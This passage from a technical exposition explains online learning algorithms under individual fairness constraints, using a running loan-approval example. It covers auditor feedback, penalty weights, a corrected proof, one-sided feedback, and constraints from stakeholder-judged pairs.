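If the auditor reports nothing, the bank still adds C copies of an arbitrary applicant with the label 0 and C copies of the same applicant with the label 1, to keep all batches the same size. Every policy makes C expected mistakes on these copies, so they don't affect learning. An algorithm that accepts weighted examples could give Amira and Ben a weight of 50 each instead of copying them.

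The added labels are not claims about the applicants. Amira may well have repaid her loan, in which case the batch contains her real file once with the label 1 and fifty times with the label 0. Nor do the added examples aim at equal treatment, as their effect on single classifiers shows:

| Classifier's decision | Mistakes on the 100 added examples |
|---|---|
| Approves only Amira | 100 |
| Approves both | 50 |
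| Approves neither | 50 |
| Approves only Ben | 0 |

Training on these examples alone pushes the policy towards approving Ben and rejecting Amira, which would be just as unfair if the two are alike. If the policy swings too far and the same pair comes up again, the auditor reports "Ben, Amira", and the bank adds a hundred examples with the opposite labels. Every policy makes 100 expected mistakes on the two sets together, so the sets cancel out. The method depends on the auditor continuing to check the policy. A bank that collected one batch of complaints and then dismissed the auditor could end up with the bias reversed.

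### Exponential weights

Any online classification algorithm with low regret can learn from the enlarged batches. The simplest to analyse is exponential weights, which gives every classifier in the class a weight and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the classifier's loss. The policy then draws a classifier at random with probability proportional to its weight.

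For a class of |H| classifiers, Bechavod and colleagues bound both the accuracy regret and the number of rounds with a violation by

(C + k) √(T ln |H|)

The bound on violations needs an extra assumption, discussed below. Both quantities grow like the square root of T, so their averages per round tend to zero.

This can take a long time. Suppose the bank considers 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as "has had a job for a year", and each classifier approves everyone who meets some chosen subset of them. There are 2³⁰ such classifiers, about a billion, so ln |H| is about 21. With C = 50 and k = 4, the bound exceeds T, and so allows a violation in every round, until about 61,000 rounds have passed. After a million rounds, it still allows violations in about a quarter of them. These are worst-case figures, and a real bank might do much better, but the paper includes no experiments.

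The other obstacle is computation, because the algorithm has to update a billion weights after every batch, even though the bound depends only on the logarithm of |H|.

### Context-FTPL and small separators

Bechavod and colleagues avoid keeping a weight for every classifier by using Context-FTPL, an algorithm that Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire introduced in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (2016). FTPL stands for "follow the perturbed leader". The leader is the classifier with the fewest mistakes on all the data so far, and an optimisation oracle can find it. But a bank that always deployed the leader would be predictable, and an adversary could keep sending applicants whom the current leader gets wrong. Context-FTPL therefore adds random fake examples to the history before each call to the oracle, so that nobody can predict which classifier the oracle will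 choose.

The fake examples must be able to change the ranking of any two classifiers. Context-FTPL takes them from a separator set, which contains at least one individual on whom any two different classifiers in the class disagree. For the billion rules above, 30 individuals are enough, one for each condition, who fails only that condition. If two rules differ, one includes a condition that the other lacks, so the first rejects the individual who fails only that condition and the second approves them.

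Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, according to *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022), Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that no oracle-efficient method can handle every class against a general adversary. Bechavod's list of classes with known small separator sets consists of conjunctions (such as the rules above), disjunctions, parities, decision lists and linear classifiers with discretised weights, and does not include neural networks.

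With a separator set of size s, Bechavod and colleagues give a bound of order

(sk/ε)^(3/4) √(T log |H|)

for both accuracy regret and violations. In the example, s = 30, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, so the first factor is about 204, compared with 54 for exponential weights. The bank gives up some of the guarantee in exchange for an algorithm it can run.

### The error in the fairness proof

In the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, Bechavod and colleagues stated that the number of violations is at most the combined-loss regret. Their argument starts with the rounds that have a violation. With only k applicants per round, the bank can make at most k fewer mistakes than the competitor, but its penalty is at least Cε higher. Since C is at least (k + 1)/ε, the bank's combined loss is higher by at least 1, so each violation adds at least 1 to the regret.

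That much is correct, but the proof then drops all the rounds without a violation from the sum. This is only valid if the bank's total loss in those rounds is at least as high as the competitor's. The bank's loss may be lower, because it can change its policy from round to round and deploy policies that are less fair than the competitor is allowed to be. Its accuracy regret can then be negative and offset the penalty for violations.

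The effect is easiest to see with a small penalty weight, so α stays at 0.1. Suppose every batch contains two applicants who will repay and two who will default, and the auditor regards all four as alike, so every distance is zero. The class contains three rules: approve everyone, reject everyone, and an accurate rule that approves exactly the two who will repay.

If the bank always uses the accurate rule, it makes no mistakes but has a gap of 1 in every round. The best fair policy can have a gap of at most 0.1. It uses the accurate rule a tenth of the time and one of the constant rules otherwise, and makes 1.8 mistakes per round on average. At C = 1, the accurate rule has a combined loss of 0.9 per round, all of it from the fairness penalty, which is half the best fair policy's 1.8. A learner that minimises the combined loss will therefore choose the accurate rule and violate fairness in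 every round. Bechavod describes this danger for any method that simply adds the two losses.

With C set to 50, violations cannot occur in every round, because each one adds more loss than the accurate rule's extra accuracy can offset. They can still occur in a fixed share of rounds. Suppose the bank runs exponential weights on the same applicants, and the auditor objects to gaps above α + ε = 0.2. In a round without a report, the accurate rule makes two fewer mistakes than either constant rule, so it gains weight and the gap widens. Once the gap passes 0.2, the auditor reports a pair. In that round the accurate rule does worse than the constant rules by 48, because the added examples count 50 against it and it avoids two mistakes. The gap then shrinks and takes about 24 rounds without a report to grow back.

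The bank therefore commits a violation in about one round out of 25 for as long as it runs the algorithm. That makes about 40,000 violations in a million rounds and 400,000 in ten million, so the number grows in proportion to T rather than its square root. The regret bound still holds because the penalties for these violations offset the bank's lower error. The bank makes about 1.6 mistakes per round, 0.2 fewer than the best fair policy, so over 24 rounds without a violation its total loss is 4.8 lower. In the round with the violation, a penalty of 5 raises the bank's loss to 6.6, which is 4.8 higher than the best fair policy's 1.8.

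### The corrected theorem

In the version of January 2022, Bechavod and colleagues acknowledge the error and add a correction term, R. It is the bank's number of mistakes in the rounds without a violation, minus the number that the best fair policy would have made in those same rounds. The corrected theorem is

number of violations ≤ combined-loss regret − R

If R is positive or zero, the original bound holds. If R is negative, the bound weakens by |R|. In the example, R falls by 4.8 every 25 rounds and reaches −192,000 after a million. The bound is then about 192,000 violations, well above the actual 40,000.

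Bechavod and colleagues assume R ≥ 0 for the rest of the paper, although they only need any surplus to grow more slowly than T. They give two reasons to expect this. One is that the auditor's judgments may fit the prediction task. If the auditor thinks that people who repay are unlike people who default, some fair policy will make very few mistakes, so the bank can hardly do better.

Their other reason is that the rounds may resemble each other, for instance because every batch is a large random sample from the same population. A policy that is fair to one batch will then usually be fair to the others. The policies the bank deploys in quiet rounds should therefore be roughly the same as the fair policies it competes with, and no more accurate.

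The example above casts doubt on this second argument, because its batches are identical and R still falls in proportion to T. The bank's gap can reach 0.2 before the auditor objects, while the competitor's gap can be no more than 0.1. That difference of ε gives the bank a small advantage in accuracy in every round without an objection, and these advantages add up. The assumption R ≥ 0 is therefore much safer when fairness requires little loss of accuracy. When satisfying the auditor conflicts with fitting the repayment data, violations may continue at a low, steady rate under a fixed C.

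The correction does not affect the accuracy guarantee. The bank still does almost as well as the best fair policy, or better, whatever the value of R.

### The square root of T, or T^(7/9)

Bechavod and colleagues state in their introduction that exponential weights and Context-FTPL both achieve a rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors. Describing the same paper in 2024, Bechavod says its efficient version achieves T^(7/9) for both regret and violations. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(7/9) is about 46,000, ignoring constants.

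Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different assumptions behind each rate. The √T rate for violations holds only if R ≥ 0 and C stays constant as T grows. A bank that doesn't want to assume R ≥ 0 can raise C instead. In the example, a weight of 500 would reduce violations from one round in 25 to one in 250. C has to grow with T for the share of rounds with violations to shrink towards zero.

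Bechavod and Roth take this route in a related setting. The bank can beat a fair policy by at most k mistakes per round, so its accuracy regret is never below −kT. Putting this into the earlier inequality gives

V ≤ (combined-loss regret + kT) / (Cε)

which needs no assumption about R. A larger C shrinks the kT term, but it also makes the combined loss larger and its regret worse. For exponential weights the best balance is C = T^(1/4), and both accuracy regret and violations then grow like T^(3/4).

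In the appendix, the general regret bound for Context-FTPL includes the square of the largest loss possible in a single round. An enlarged batch contains at least C examples with the label 0, and a classifier might approve them all, so this largest loss is at least C. But Bechavod and colleagues' final bound uses the factor for a largest loss of 1. Replacing 1 with C multiplies the bound by roughly C, which is 50 in the running example.

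If C is fixed, this changes only the constant, and the rate remains √T. If C grows with T, the rate changes too. Balancing regret against violations then gives about T^0.82 with the extra factor and T^0.71 without it. T^(7/9), about T^0.78, lies between the two.

The appendix does not derive T^(7/9). The figure may come from an earlier draft, because Bechavod and Roth also describe a scheme for estimating the policy's probabilities that is in neither the conference version nor the corrected one.

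Such a scheme is necessary because Context-FTPL produces only one classifier per call to the oracle, and the auditor needs probabilities. The appendix suggests averaging many calls per round, and Bechavod puts the number at T. Over 10,000 rounds with batches of four, 10,000 calls per round are enough to estimate all the probabilities to within about 0.027, with 95% confidence. But this takes 100 million calls in total, and by the end each call has to fit a classifier to around a million examples, most of them copies.

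According to Bechavod and Roth, the original scheme also limits the adversary, whose choice of applicants in a round may depend on what happened up to two rounds earlier but not on the current policy. This would exclude applicants who learn how the bank is scoring people this month and adjust their files to match. Bechavod and Roth's own scheme removes that restriction. Bechavod later improved on the T^(7/9) rate, without any assumption about R, by letting the penalty weight change as reports come in. The method in that paper also needs far fewer calls to the oracle, because it shows the auditor only a rough estimate of the policy's probabilities for the current batch.

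## Adjusting the penalty as violations arrive, and learning when rejected applicants' outcomes are unseen

The reduction of Bechavod, Jung and Wu uses the same penalty weight in every round. The right weight depends on how strict the auditors are, which the bank learns only from their complaints. Bechavod's *Monotone Individual Fairness* addresses this in two versions. The conference version fixes the weight at a better value, and a longer version adjusts it as complaints come in. Both also cover lenders who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

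### Why no fixed weight is right

Bechavod writes the loss for one round as

(expected mistakes on the batch) / k + λ × (fairness penalty on the reported pair)

where k is the number of applicants and λ is the penalty weight. Without a report, the second term is zero. Dividing by k only changes the units, so C = 50 with four applicants corresponds to λ = 12.5. The bank no longer adds copies of anyone's file. It gives the optimisation oracle Amira with the label 0 and Ben with the label 1, each with weight λ.

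In the earlier example, where the auditor regards all four applicants as alike, the accurate rule's advantage over a constant rule is 0.5 per round in the new units. The auditor never stops complaining if λ is below 0.5, and complains in about 0.5/λ of the rounds if λ is above 0.5.

If the bank chose a very large λ, each complaint would outweigh the repayment data from many rounds. At λ = 125, a single report cancels the advantage that the accurate rule gains over 250 rounds. The regret bound for Context-FTPL, the algorithm that chooses the policy, also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in a round, roughly 1 + λ.

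Up to constants, a fixed weight λ gives an accuracy regret of at most λ√T and at most √T + T/λ violations. At λ = 1 the regret bound is only √T, but the bound on violations exceeds the number of rounds, T. The conference version sets λ = T^(1/4), the same balance as for exponential weights, which makes both bounds T^(3/4).

### One round of the algorithm

The longer version treats the problem as a game between two players, both of them software. One chooses the policy to make the loss small, and the other chooses λ to make it large. Each round has five steps:

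1. Context-FTPL determines a policy π from the data so far. The bank can draw classifiers from π but cannot read off its probabilities.
2. A batch of applicants arrives.
3. The bank draws many classifiers and averages their predictions for these applicants. The average, π̃, is an estimate of π.
4. The auditor examines π̃ and reports a pair or nothing.
5. The bank adds the round's loss to the history that Context-FTPL learns from, and updates λ.

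The update in step 5 uses online gradient descent, a standard method that takes a small step after each round in the direction that would have improved the last result. Here it is

new λ = max(0, λ + μ(u − μλ))

where μ = 1/√T is the step size and u is the fairness penalty on the reported pair before weighting. After a report, u is about ε/2, where ε is the margin between the auditor's limit and the stricter standard for the fair competitor. Without a report u is zero. The term −μλ pulls the weight slowly back towards zero, so λ cannot grow indefinitely at no cost.

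Over 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, each report raises λ by about 0.0005, and each round without a report lowers it by 0.01%. In the example with four similar applicants, λ starts at zero and the auditor reports a violation in each of roughly the first 2,000 rounds. By then λ is close to 1, enough to cancel the lead that the accurate rule built up while the penalty was small. Reports then become less frequent, and the run ends with λ near 1.5 and a total of about 5,200 reports. The same calculation for a million rounds gives about 166,000 reports. A run 100 times as long produces 32 times as many reports, as a rate of T^(3/4) predicts.

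This calculation assumes that the policy responds quickly to accumulated losses. On the same assumption, the conference version's fixed weight of 10 would produce only about 500 reports in 10,000 rounds. The moving weight therefore protects applicants less well in this example, where fairness and accuracy conflict sharply. It should do better where they hardly conflict. If the auditor seldom complains, λ stays near zero and the bank learns almost as if there were no constraint. With a fixed weight of 10, the bank must learn cautiously throughout in case penalties of that size arrive.

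### Why the auditor applies a stricter limit

The auditor sees only the estimate π̃, but the theorem counts violations by the policy π itself. If π̃ treats two applicants slightly more alike than π does, the auditor could miss a violation. Bechavod therefore has the auditor object to differences in treatment slightly smaller than those that count as violations.

In this paper a gap counts as a violation above d + α, and the fair competitor must keep every gap within d + α − ε. The auditor objects to an estimated gap above d + α − ε/2, halfway between the two. Set α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and let the distance between Amira and Ben be 0.05:

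| Limit on the gap between Amira and Ben | Value |
|---|---|
| Fair competitor stays within | 0.15 |
| Auditor objects to an estimate above | 0.20 |
| Violation begins above | 0.25 |

The bank draws enough classifiers to bring each estimated probability within ε/8 = 0.0125 of the true one, so an estimated gap is off by at most 0.025. If the true gap is above 0.25, the estimate is above 0.225 and the auditor reports it. If the auditor reports a pair, the true gap is above 0.175, which is 0.025 more than the competitor's largest possible gap. As in the 2020 proof, this 0.025 margin does not depend on the distance.

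A loan officer who cannot state distances will probably struggle to tighten a tolerance by 0.05 on request. The bank can instead take the officer's natural limit as the middle row and count only gaps that exceed it by more than 0.05 as violations. The theorem still holds, but it then doesn't cover some complaints that the officer would consider justified.

### How many calls to the oracle

Every draw requires a call to the optimisation oracle. The 2020 method needed T calls per round, while Bechavod needs

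64 × ln(2kT/δ) / ε²

where δ is the probability that some estimate is too inaccurate. If ε equals α, this is of order 1/α², apart from a logarithm. The saving comes from estimating the policy only for the k applicants in the current batch, and only accurately enough for the auditor.

On short runs, the new method needs more calls than the older one, and each call fits a classifier to the whole history. With k = 4, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 91,000 calls per round at T = 10,000, nine times as many as the older method. The two methods need the same number at about 107,000 rounds, and at a million rounds the new method needs about 121,000 calls per round instead of a million. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies how many such calls are necessary in online learning without a fairness constraint.

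### The bound on violations

Let A be the bank's total mistakes minus those of the best fair competitor, and let U be the sum of u over all rounds. Context-FTPL guarantees that the bank's policies do nearly as well as the competitor at the weights the bank actually used. The competitor's fairness penalty is never positive, so it drops out. Online gradient descent guarantees that those weights did nearly as well, from the opposing player's point of view, as any single weight λ chosen in hindsight. Adding the two guarantees gives, for every λ ≥ 0,

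A/k + λU − λ²√T ≤ B

where B is of order √T.

At λ = 0 this becomes A ≤ kB, so accuracy regret grows like √T. For violations, the proof needs a limit on how far the bank can beat the fair competitor. It can make at most k fewer mistakes per round, so A/k is at least −T, and

λU − λ²√T ≤ B + T

This also holds for every λ, so we can pick the value that makes the left side largest, λ = U/(2√T). The result is

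U² ≤ 4√T × (B + T)

The right side is of order T^(3/2), so U is of order T^(3/4). Each violation adds at least ε/4 to U, so the number of violations is of order T^(3/4)/ε. The bank does not need to know λ, which appears only in the proof.

Nearly all of the bound comes from the T term, which allows for the bank being more accurate than any fair policy. If the bank is not more accurate, then A is at least zero, the T term disappears, and violations grow like √T. Bechavod, Jung and Wu reached a similar rate by assuming that the bank has no such advantage. The new theorem does not need that assumption, and its bound is at worst T^(3/4).

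### Trading accuracy for fairness

A bank that cares more about fairness can divide the error term in the loss by T^(2b), for some b between 0 and 1/4. The accuracy surplus then counts for less, and violations fall to T^(3/4 − b), but regret rises to T^(1/2 + 2b). Both rates are T^(2/3) when b = 1/12.

| Method | Regret | Violations | Both at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 reduction | T^(7/9) | T^(7/9) | 1,292 and 1,292 |
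| Fixed weight, λ = T^(1/4) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Moving weight, b = 0 | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | 100 and 1,000 |
| Moving weight, b = 1/12 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 464 and 464 |
| Moving weight, b = 1/4 | T | T^(1/2) | 10,000 and 100 |

The last row guarantees nothing about accuracy, since a regret of order T is no better than that of a constant prediction.

The figures in the right-hand column leave out constants, so they are not forecasts and don't show which method is best at T = 10,000. At that length, T^(7/9) is only 2.8 times T^(2/3), so a constant three times as large for the T^(2/3) method would cancel its improvement.

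The real constants are far larger than three. For the moving weight, the proof's regret bound includes the factor 320 × s^(3/2) × k^(3/2) × ln|H|, where s is the size of the separator set and |H| is the number of classifiers. In the earlier example, with a billion approval rules, 30 separating individuals and batches of four, this factor is about 8.7 million. The bound then exceeds the number of mistakes the bank could make until about 76 trillion rounds have passed. The theorem therefore gives this bank no numerical guarantee for any realistic number of loans, although worst-case analyses are usually pessimistic and the algorithm may learn much faster.

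### When rejected applicants' outcomes stay hidden

So far we have assumed that the bank eventually learns whether every applicant would have repaid. Real lenders learn this only about the people they lend to, and universities see grades only for students they admit. Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting", because an inspector has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good.

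One-sided feedback can preserve an early mistake. Suppose the first few applicants with a gap in their employment history happen to default. If the bank then rejects everyone with such a gap, it never sees another outcome that could correct its estimate of their risk. Bechavod and Roth argue that a learner has to account for this explicitly, or feedback loops may amplify historical bias and disguise it.

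The problem also differs from the usual bandit problem, in which a learner always sees the loss for the action it took. If the bank approves Amira and she repays, it learns that approval was right and rejection would have been wrong, but if it rejects her, it doesn't learn whether it made a mistake.

The auditor's feedback is still complete, because the auditor sees predicted probabilities for everyone in the batch, including applicants the bank then rejects. Only the rejected applicants' repayment labels are missing.

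### Charging half a mistake for every rejection

Bechavod and Roth handle the missing labels by changing the loss. The loss is still 1 for approving someone who defaults and 0 for approving someone who repays, but it is ½ for every rejection, whoever the applicant is.

| Applicant | Old loss: approve | Old loss: reject | New loss: approve | New loss: reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
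| Would default | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Rejecting someone who would repay, or approving someone who would default, is now worse than the correct decision by ½ instead of 1. Every difference in loss between two policies is therefore halved, so the best policy is unchanged and the original regret is twice the new one. The bank always knows its new loss, even for people it rejected.

Bechavod and Roth keep the 2020 technique of adding C copies of each person in a reported pair. The bank supplies their labels itself, so nothing about the copies is hidden.

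The result is a contextual combinatorial semi-bandit problem, for which algorithms already exist. In this problem, a learner chooses several items each round, incurs the sum of their losses, and observes only the losses of the items it chose. Here the items are "approve Amira", "reject Amira", "approve Ben" and so on. Each classifier picks one item for each applicant, and the applicants' files determine which combinations are available.

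The algorithm has to estimate the losses it did not observe. If the bank approves Amira with probability 0.25, it sees the loss from approving her only a quarter of the time, and multiplying that loss by four whenever it appears gives the right average. Context-FTPL's semi-bandit variant has no direct access to this probability, so it uses geometric resampling, which draws new classifiers until one approves her. This takes four draws on average, so the number of draws can serve as the multiplier. Capping the number of draws limits computation but introduces a small bias.

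### Rates with one-sided feedback

Bechavod and Roth apply two algorithms to the converted problem. Exp2, a relative of exponential weights, has a combined-loss regret of order C^(3/2) × √T. Raising C increases this regret more than before because the copies lengthen the batch as well as increasing the possible loss. The possible accuracy surplus adds T/C to the bound on violations. Setting C = T^(1/5) balances this term against the regret and gives bounds of order T^(4/5) on both regret and violations. But Exp2 keeps a weight for every classifier, so it could not handle a billion of them.

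The oracle-efficient alternative, Context-Semi-Bandit-FTPL, has a combined-loss regret of order C^(11/4) × T^(2/3). Because this regret grows so quickly with C, the best choice of C is only T^(4/45), or about two copies per person at T = 10,000. Regret and violations are then both of order T^(41/45).

Bechavod improves on this by putting λ directly into the loss, so a heavier penalty doesn't lengthen the batch. The conference version fixes λ at T^(1/6) and gets T^(5/6) for both regret and violations. Adjusting λ as violations arrive keeps violations at T^(5/6) and reduces regret to T^(2/3). The update rule for λ is the same as before because it depends on the auditor's reports, not on repayment.

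| Method | Oracle-efficient | Regret | Violations | Both at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp2 | No | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) | 1,585 and 1,585 |
| Context-Semi-Bandit-FTPL with copies | Yes | T^(41/45) | T^(41/45) | 4,410 and 4,410 |
| Fixed weight, λ = T^(1/6) | Yes | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) | 2,154 and 2,154 |
| Moving weight | Yes | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 464 and 2,154 |
| Moving weight, balanced | Yes | T^(7/9) | T^(7/9) | 1,292 and 1,292 |

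The balanced version matches the rate that the 2020 method achieved with every label visible, and it has a slightly better exponent than Exp2. Its resampling takes about k²T^(1/3) extra oracle calls per round. The constants are at least as large as before, so the figures for T = 10,000 again show only how the exponents compare.

These theorems also leave out the full cost of defaults. To learn about people it would normally reject, the bank has to approve some of them, and some will default. The regret bound counts each default as one mistake, the same as rejecting a good customer, although a default usually costs the lender more and can leave the borrower in debt. The model also assumes that the bank sees whether a loan is repaid before the next round begins, but real loans take months or years to resolve.

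### How many violations are unavoidable

Nobody appears to have proved a lower bound for this setting. In the paper's conclusion, Bechavod asks how many violations an algorithm must commit if its regret grows more slowly than T. Predicting the same value for everyone causes no violations but gives regret of order T. Any other policy risks a violation, because the learner initially knows neither the labels nor the auditor's distances.

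The closest results come from online learning with long-term constraints, where a learner must stay within limits that change each round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reports that the bound on violations in this setting fell from T^(3/4) in 2022 to roughly √T in 2024, with regret of √T in both cases. It may therefore be possible to improve the T^(3/4) in Bechavod's theorem. But these learners see the whole constraint after each round, whereas a bank with an auditor sees at most one pair. These learners also generally update an explicit weight for every classifier, which is impractical for a large class.

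With weaker feedback, it can be impossible to keep both regret and total violation low. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) considers a learner who chooses a number between 0 and 1, earns more for a higher number, and gets a possibly noisy reading of how far that number is from a limit. In one scenario, the limit is always 0.5 and the readings are off by 0.3 in a random direction. In the other, the readings are exact but the limit jumps randomly between 0.2 and 0.8. The readings look the same in both, so the learner can't tell which scenario it is in. Staying low to be safe loses earnings in the first, and going up to 0.5 breaks the limit half the time in the second. Aggarwal proves that in at least one scenario, regret or total violation must be at least T/10 over T rounds.

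Aggarwal adds up the violations in every round without letting slack in one round offset excess in another. This measure is also appropriate for fairness, because treating Ben well in March does not make up for treating him badly in April. The impossibility result does not apply directly to auditors, because in Bechavod's model every report is correct by definition. But it suggests a problem for a bank that wants to respect an auditor's considered judgment and has only hasty, error-prone reports to go on. The bank could not tell a careless auditor from one whose standards had changed, and might be unable to keep both regret and violations low.

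Avoiding violations altogether also increases regret. In a bandit problem with a Lipschitz fairness constraint, *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives algorithms that satisfy the constraint while they learn. Their regret has the usual √T term and another of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)), where d ≥ 4 is the number of features. With ten features, the second term is T^(8/9), or about 3,600 at T = 10,000, compared with 100 for the first.

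### Auditors whose standards change

All these guarantees compare the bank with a single policy that satisfied every auditor in every round. Against an adversary, no learner can match the best policy that is fair only on average, according to a 2009 result cited by Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*.

When standards change, few policies other than constant ones may satisfy every auditor. The strict comparison then becomes easy to meet, because a bank can match a constant policy without learning much. Bechavod, Lu and Roth instead compare the learner with a benchmark that may change over time, as long as it satisfies each round's constraints. Their decision makers know their own constraints and can evaluate them from a predicted outcome. No one seems to have extended the idea to auditors who reveal only violations.

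Bechavod and Roth also ask whether the problem becomes easier if each round's panel is drawn at random, like a jury, instead of chosen by an adversary. Random selection would describe most real panels better and might permit a simpler algorithm.

### No experiments so far

Neither Bechavod and Roth nor Bechavod reports an experiment, and no one else seems to have published an implementation as of late 2026. Even a simulation on existing loan data, with a program as the auditor, could answer several questions that the theory leaves open: how many violations occur in the first few thousand rounds, how λ behaves when auditors disagree, and whether a few hundred draws per round would be enough instead of the 91,000 in the formula.

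## Learning from pairs judged in advance

An auditor has to stay available for as long as the bank is learning. Jung and colleagues instead collect people's judgments once, before training, and a program can then check any number of candidate policies against the stored answers. The drawbacks are that the judges never see a prediction and that pairs nobody judged remain unconstrained.

### Four possible answers

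A stakeholder, meaning someone whom the decisions affect or who knows the field, compares two files and chooses one of four answers. For Amira and Ben, the answers translate into constraints as follows:

| Answer | Constraint on the policy | Ordered constraints |
|---|---|---|
| They may be treated differently | none | 0 |
| Ben should do at least as well as Amira | π(Amira) ≤ π(Ben) | 1 |
| Amira should do at least as well as Ben | π(Ben) ≤ π(Amira) | 1 |
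| They should be treated the same | both of the above | 2 |

The constraints apply to the probability of approval, not to the outcome of the random draw.

A similarity metric is symmetric, so it cannot express the one-sided answers. A loan officer may have no idea how far apart Amira and Carla should be, yet be sure that Carla, who defaulted last year, should not have the better chance of a loan.

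The people judging the pairs don't say whether anyone should be approved. Jung and colleagues treat fairness as a question of equal treatment and leave the correctness of decisions to the learning algorithm. They illustrate the distinction with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the 1960s protests at Columbia University. He reportedly said that the police had been unjust to hit him without provocation, but not unfair, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

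The answers don't have to be consistent. If one stakeholder wants Amira to do at least as well as Ben and another wants the reverse, the two constraints together require equal treatment, which neither asked for. One person can produce the same effect by ranking Amira above Ben, Ben above a third applicant, and that applicant above Amira. Giving everyone the same prediction still satisfies every constraint.

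### Two ways to relax the constraints

Enforcing every answer exactly could make the policy very inaccurate, so Jung and colleagues allow some slack. They look for the policy with the fewest expected errors on n training examples, subject to

π(x_i) − π(x_j) ≤ γ + e_ij for every ordered pair (i, j)

(sum of w_ij × e_ij over all ordered pairs) / |A| ≤ η

The weight w_ij is the share of stakeholders who said that person j should do at least as well as person i, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs they considered. The slack γ applies to each pair and serves the same purpose as the auditor's tolerance α. It is unrelated to the panel threshold that Bechavod and Roth also call γ. The nonnegative excess e_ij is the part of a pair's gap above γ, and η limits the weighted average of these excesses.

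Jung and colleagues take their example from tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, the player James Blake wrote that he had said worse without being penalised. Suppose an umpire lets Blake off 80% of the time and Williams 50% of the time, and a stakeholder thinks Williams should be treated at least as well as Blake. The gap is 0.3, which exceeds γ = 0.1 by 0.2.

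For η, they add a third player, John McEnroe, whom the umpire lets off 90% of the time. Half of the stakeholders think Williams should do as well as Blake, and 70% think she should do as well as McEnroe. Three players make six ordered pairs, so with γ = 0 the weighted average excess is

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 ≈ 0.072

This is just above a limit of η = 0.07. With γ = 0.1, each excess shrinks by 0.1 and the average falls to about 0.052, so the same umpire complies.

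Because η limits the average violation, a policy can concentrate its violations on a few people. Across 1,000 ordered pairs, η = 0.01 allows a total violation of 10. A policy could reach that total by ignoring ten unanimous judgments, each time approving one person with certainty and rejecting the other with certainty.

At η = 0, the policy may not exceed γ on any pair that even one stakeholder constrained, so it makes no difference how many stakeholders asked for the constraint. The weights matter only when η is above zero.

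### A learner and a constraint-setter

Jung and colleagues solve the problem by adapting a group-fairness method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). Like Bechavod's moving weight, the method relies on a game between two algorithms. A learner chooses a classifier to minimise the error plus the weighted violations, and a constraint-setter opposes it by setting a separate penalty weight, or multiplier, for each constraint.

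Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, with constraints such as statistical parity. It generally matched or beat three existing methods, and in most cases it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. It works for any constraint that is linear in the policy's predictions, including a limit on the gap between two people's probabilities.

Individual constraints are far more numerous than group constraints. Equal approval rates for two groups take four inequalities in Agarwal and colleagues' formulation, while the 5,829 people in Jung and colleagues' experiment form about 34 million ordered pairs. But Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. With everything else equal, going from four constraints to 34 million makes the bound about 11 times larger.

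In Jung and colleagues' version, each round has three steps:

1. The constraint-setter divides a limited budget of multipliers among the ordered pairs, giving more to pairs with large violations so far. It also sets a price τ on excess, which rises when the average excess is above η.
2. The learner calls the optimisation oracle to find the best classifier for these multipliers.
3. The learner decides which pairs to excuse. It excuses a pair when the price of doing so, τ × w_ij / |A|, is no higher than the pair's multiplier.

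Suppose there are 100 ordered pairs, τ is 10 and a pair's multiplier is 0.05. If all the stakeholders asked for the constraint, the penalty for excusing it is 0.10 and the learner must respect it. If only 40% asked for it, the penalty is 0.04 and the learner excuses it. There is no penalty for excusing a pair that nobody constrained.

After the last round, the method outputs a policy that picks one of the rounds' classifiers at random, with equal probability.

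### From multipliers to costs

The oracle in step 2 solves a cost-sensitive classification problem. Each training example has one cost for approving the person and another for rejecting them, and the oracle returns the classifier with the lowest total cost. Without fairness constraints, a wrong decision has cost 1/n and a right one has cost 0. Each multiplier λ_ij raises the cost of approving person i by λ_ij and lowers the cost of approving person j by the same amount.

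Suppose n = 100, so an ordinary mistake has a cost of 0.01, and the only multiplier is 0.05, on the constraint that Ben should do at least as well as Amira. Many learning programs accept labels and weights but not pairs of costs. Agarwal and colleagues convert each pair into a label, which is the decision with the lower cost, and a weight, which is the difference between the two costs.

| Person | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
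|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, if she repaid | 0.01 | 0.05 | reject | 0.04 |
| Amira, if she defaulted | 0 | 0.06 | reject | 0.06 |
| Ben, if he repaid | 0.01 | −0.05 | approve | 0.06 |
| Ben, if he defaulted | 0 | −0.04 | approve | 0.04 |
| Anyone else who repaid | 0.01 | 0 | approve | 0.01 |
| Anyone else who defaulted | 0 | 0.01 | reject | 0.01 |

If both repaid, Amira now counts as much as four ordinary applicants with the wrong label, and Ben as much as six with the correct label. Adding five copies of each to the data, with Amira's labelled 0 and Ben's labelled 1, would have the same effect. Bechavod and colleagues apply the same transformation to an auditor's report.

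It also overcorrects in the same way, because approving only Ben now gives the lowest total loss. If the stakeholder asked for equal treatment, this breaks the reverse constraint, and the constraint-setter starts to raise that constraint's multiplier. The two multipliers have opposite effects, so only their difference matters. Once it falls below 0.01, approving both gives the lowest total loss. In effect, the constraint-setter repeats the auditor's check in every round, using the stored answers.

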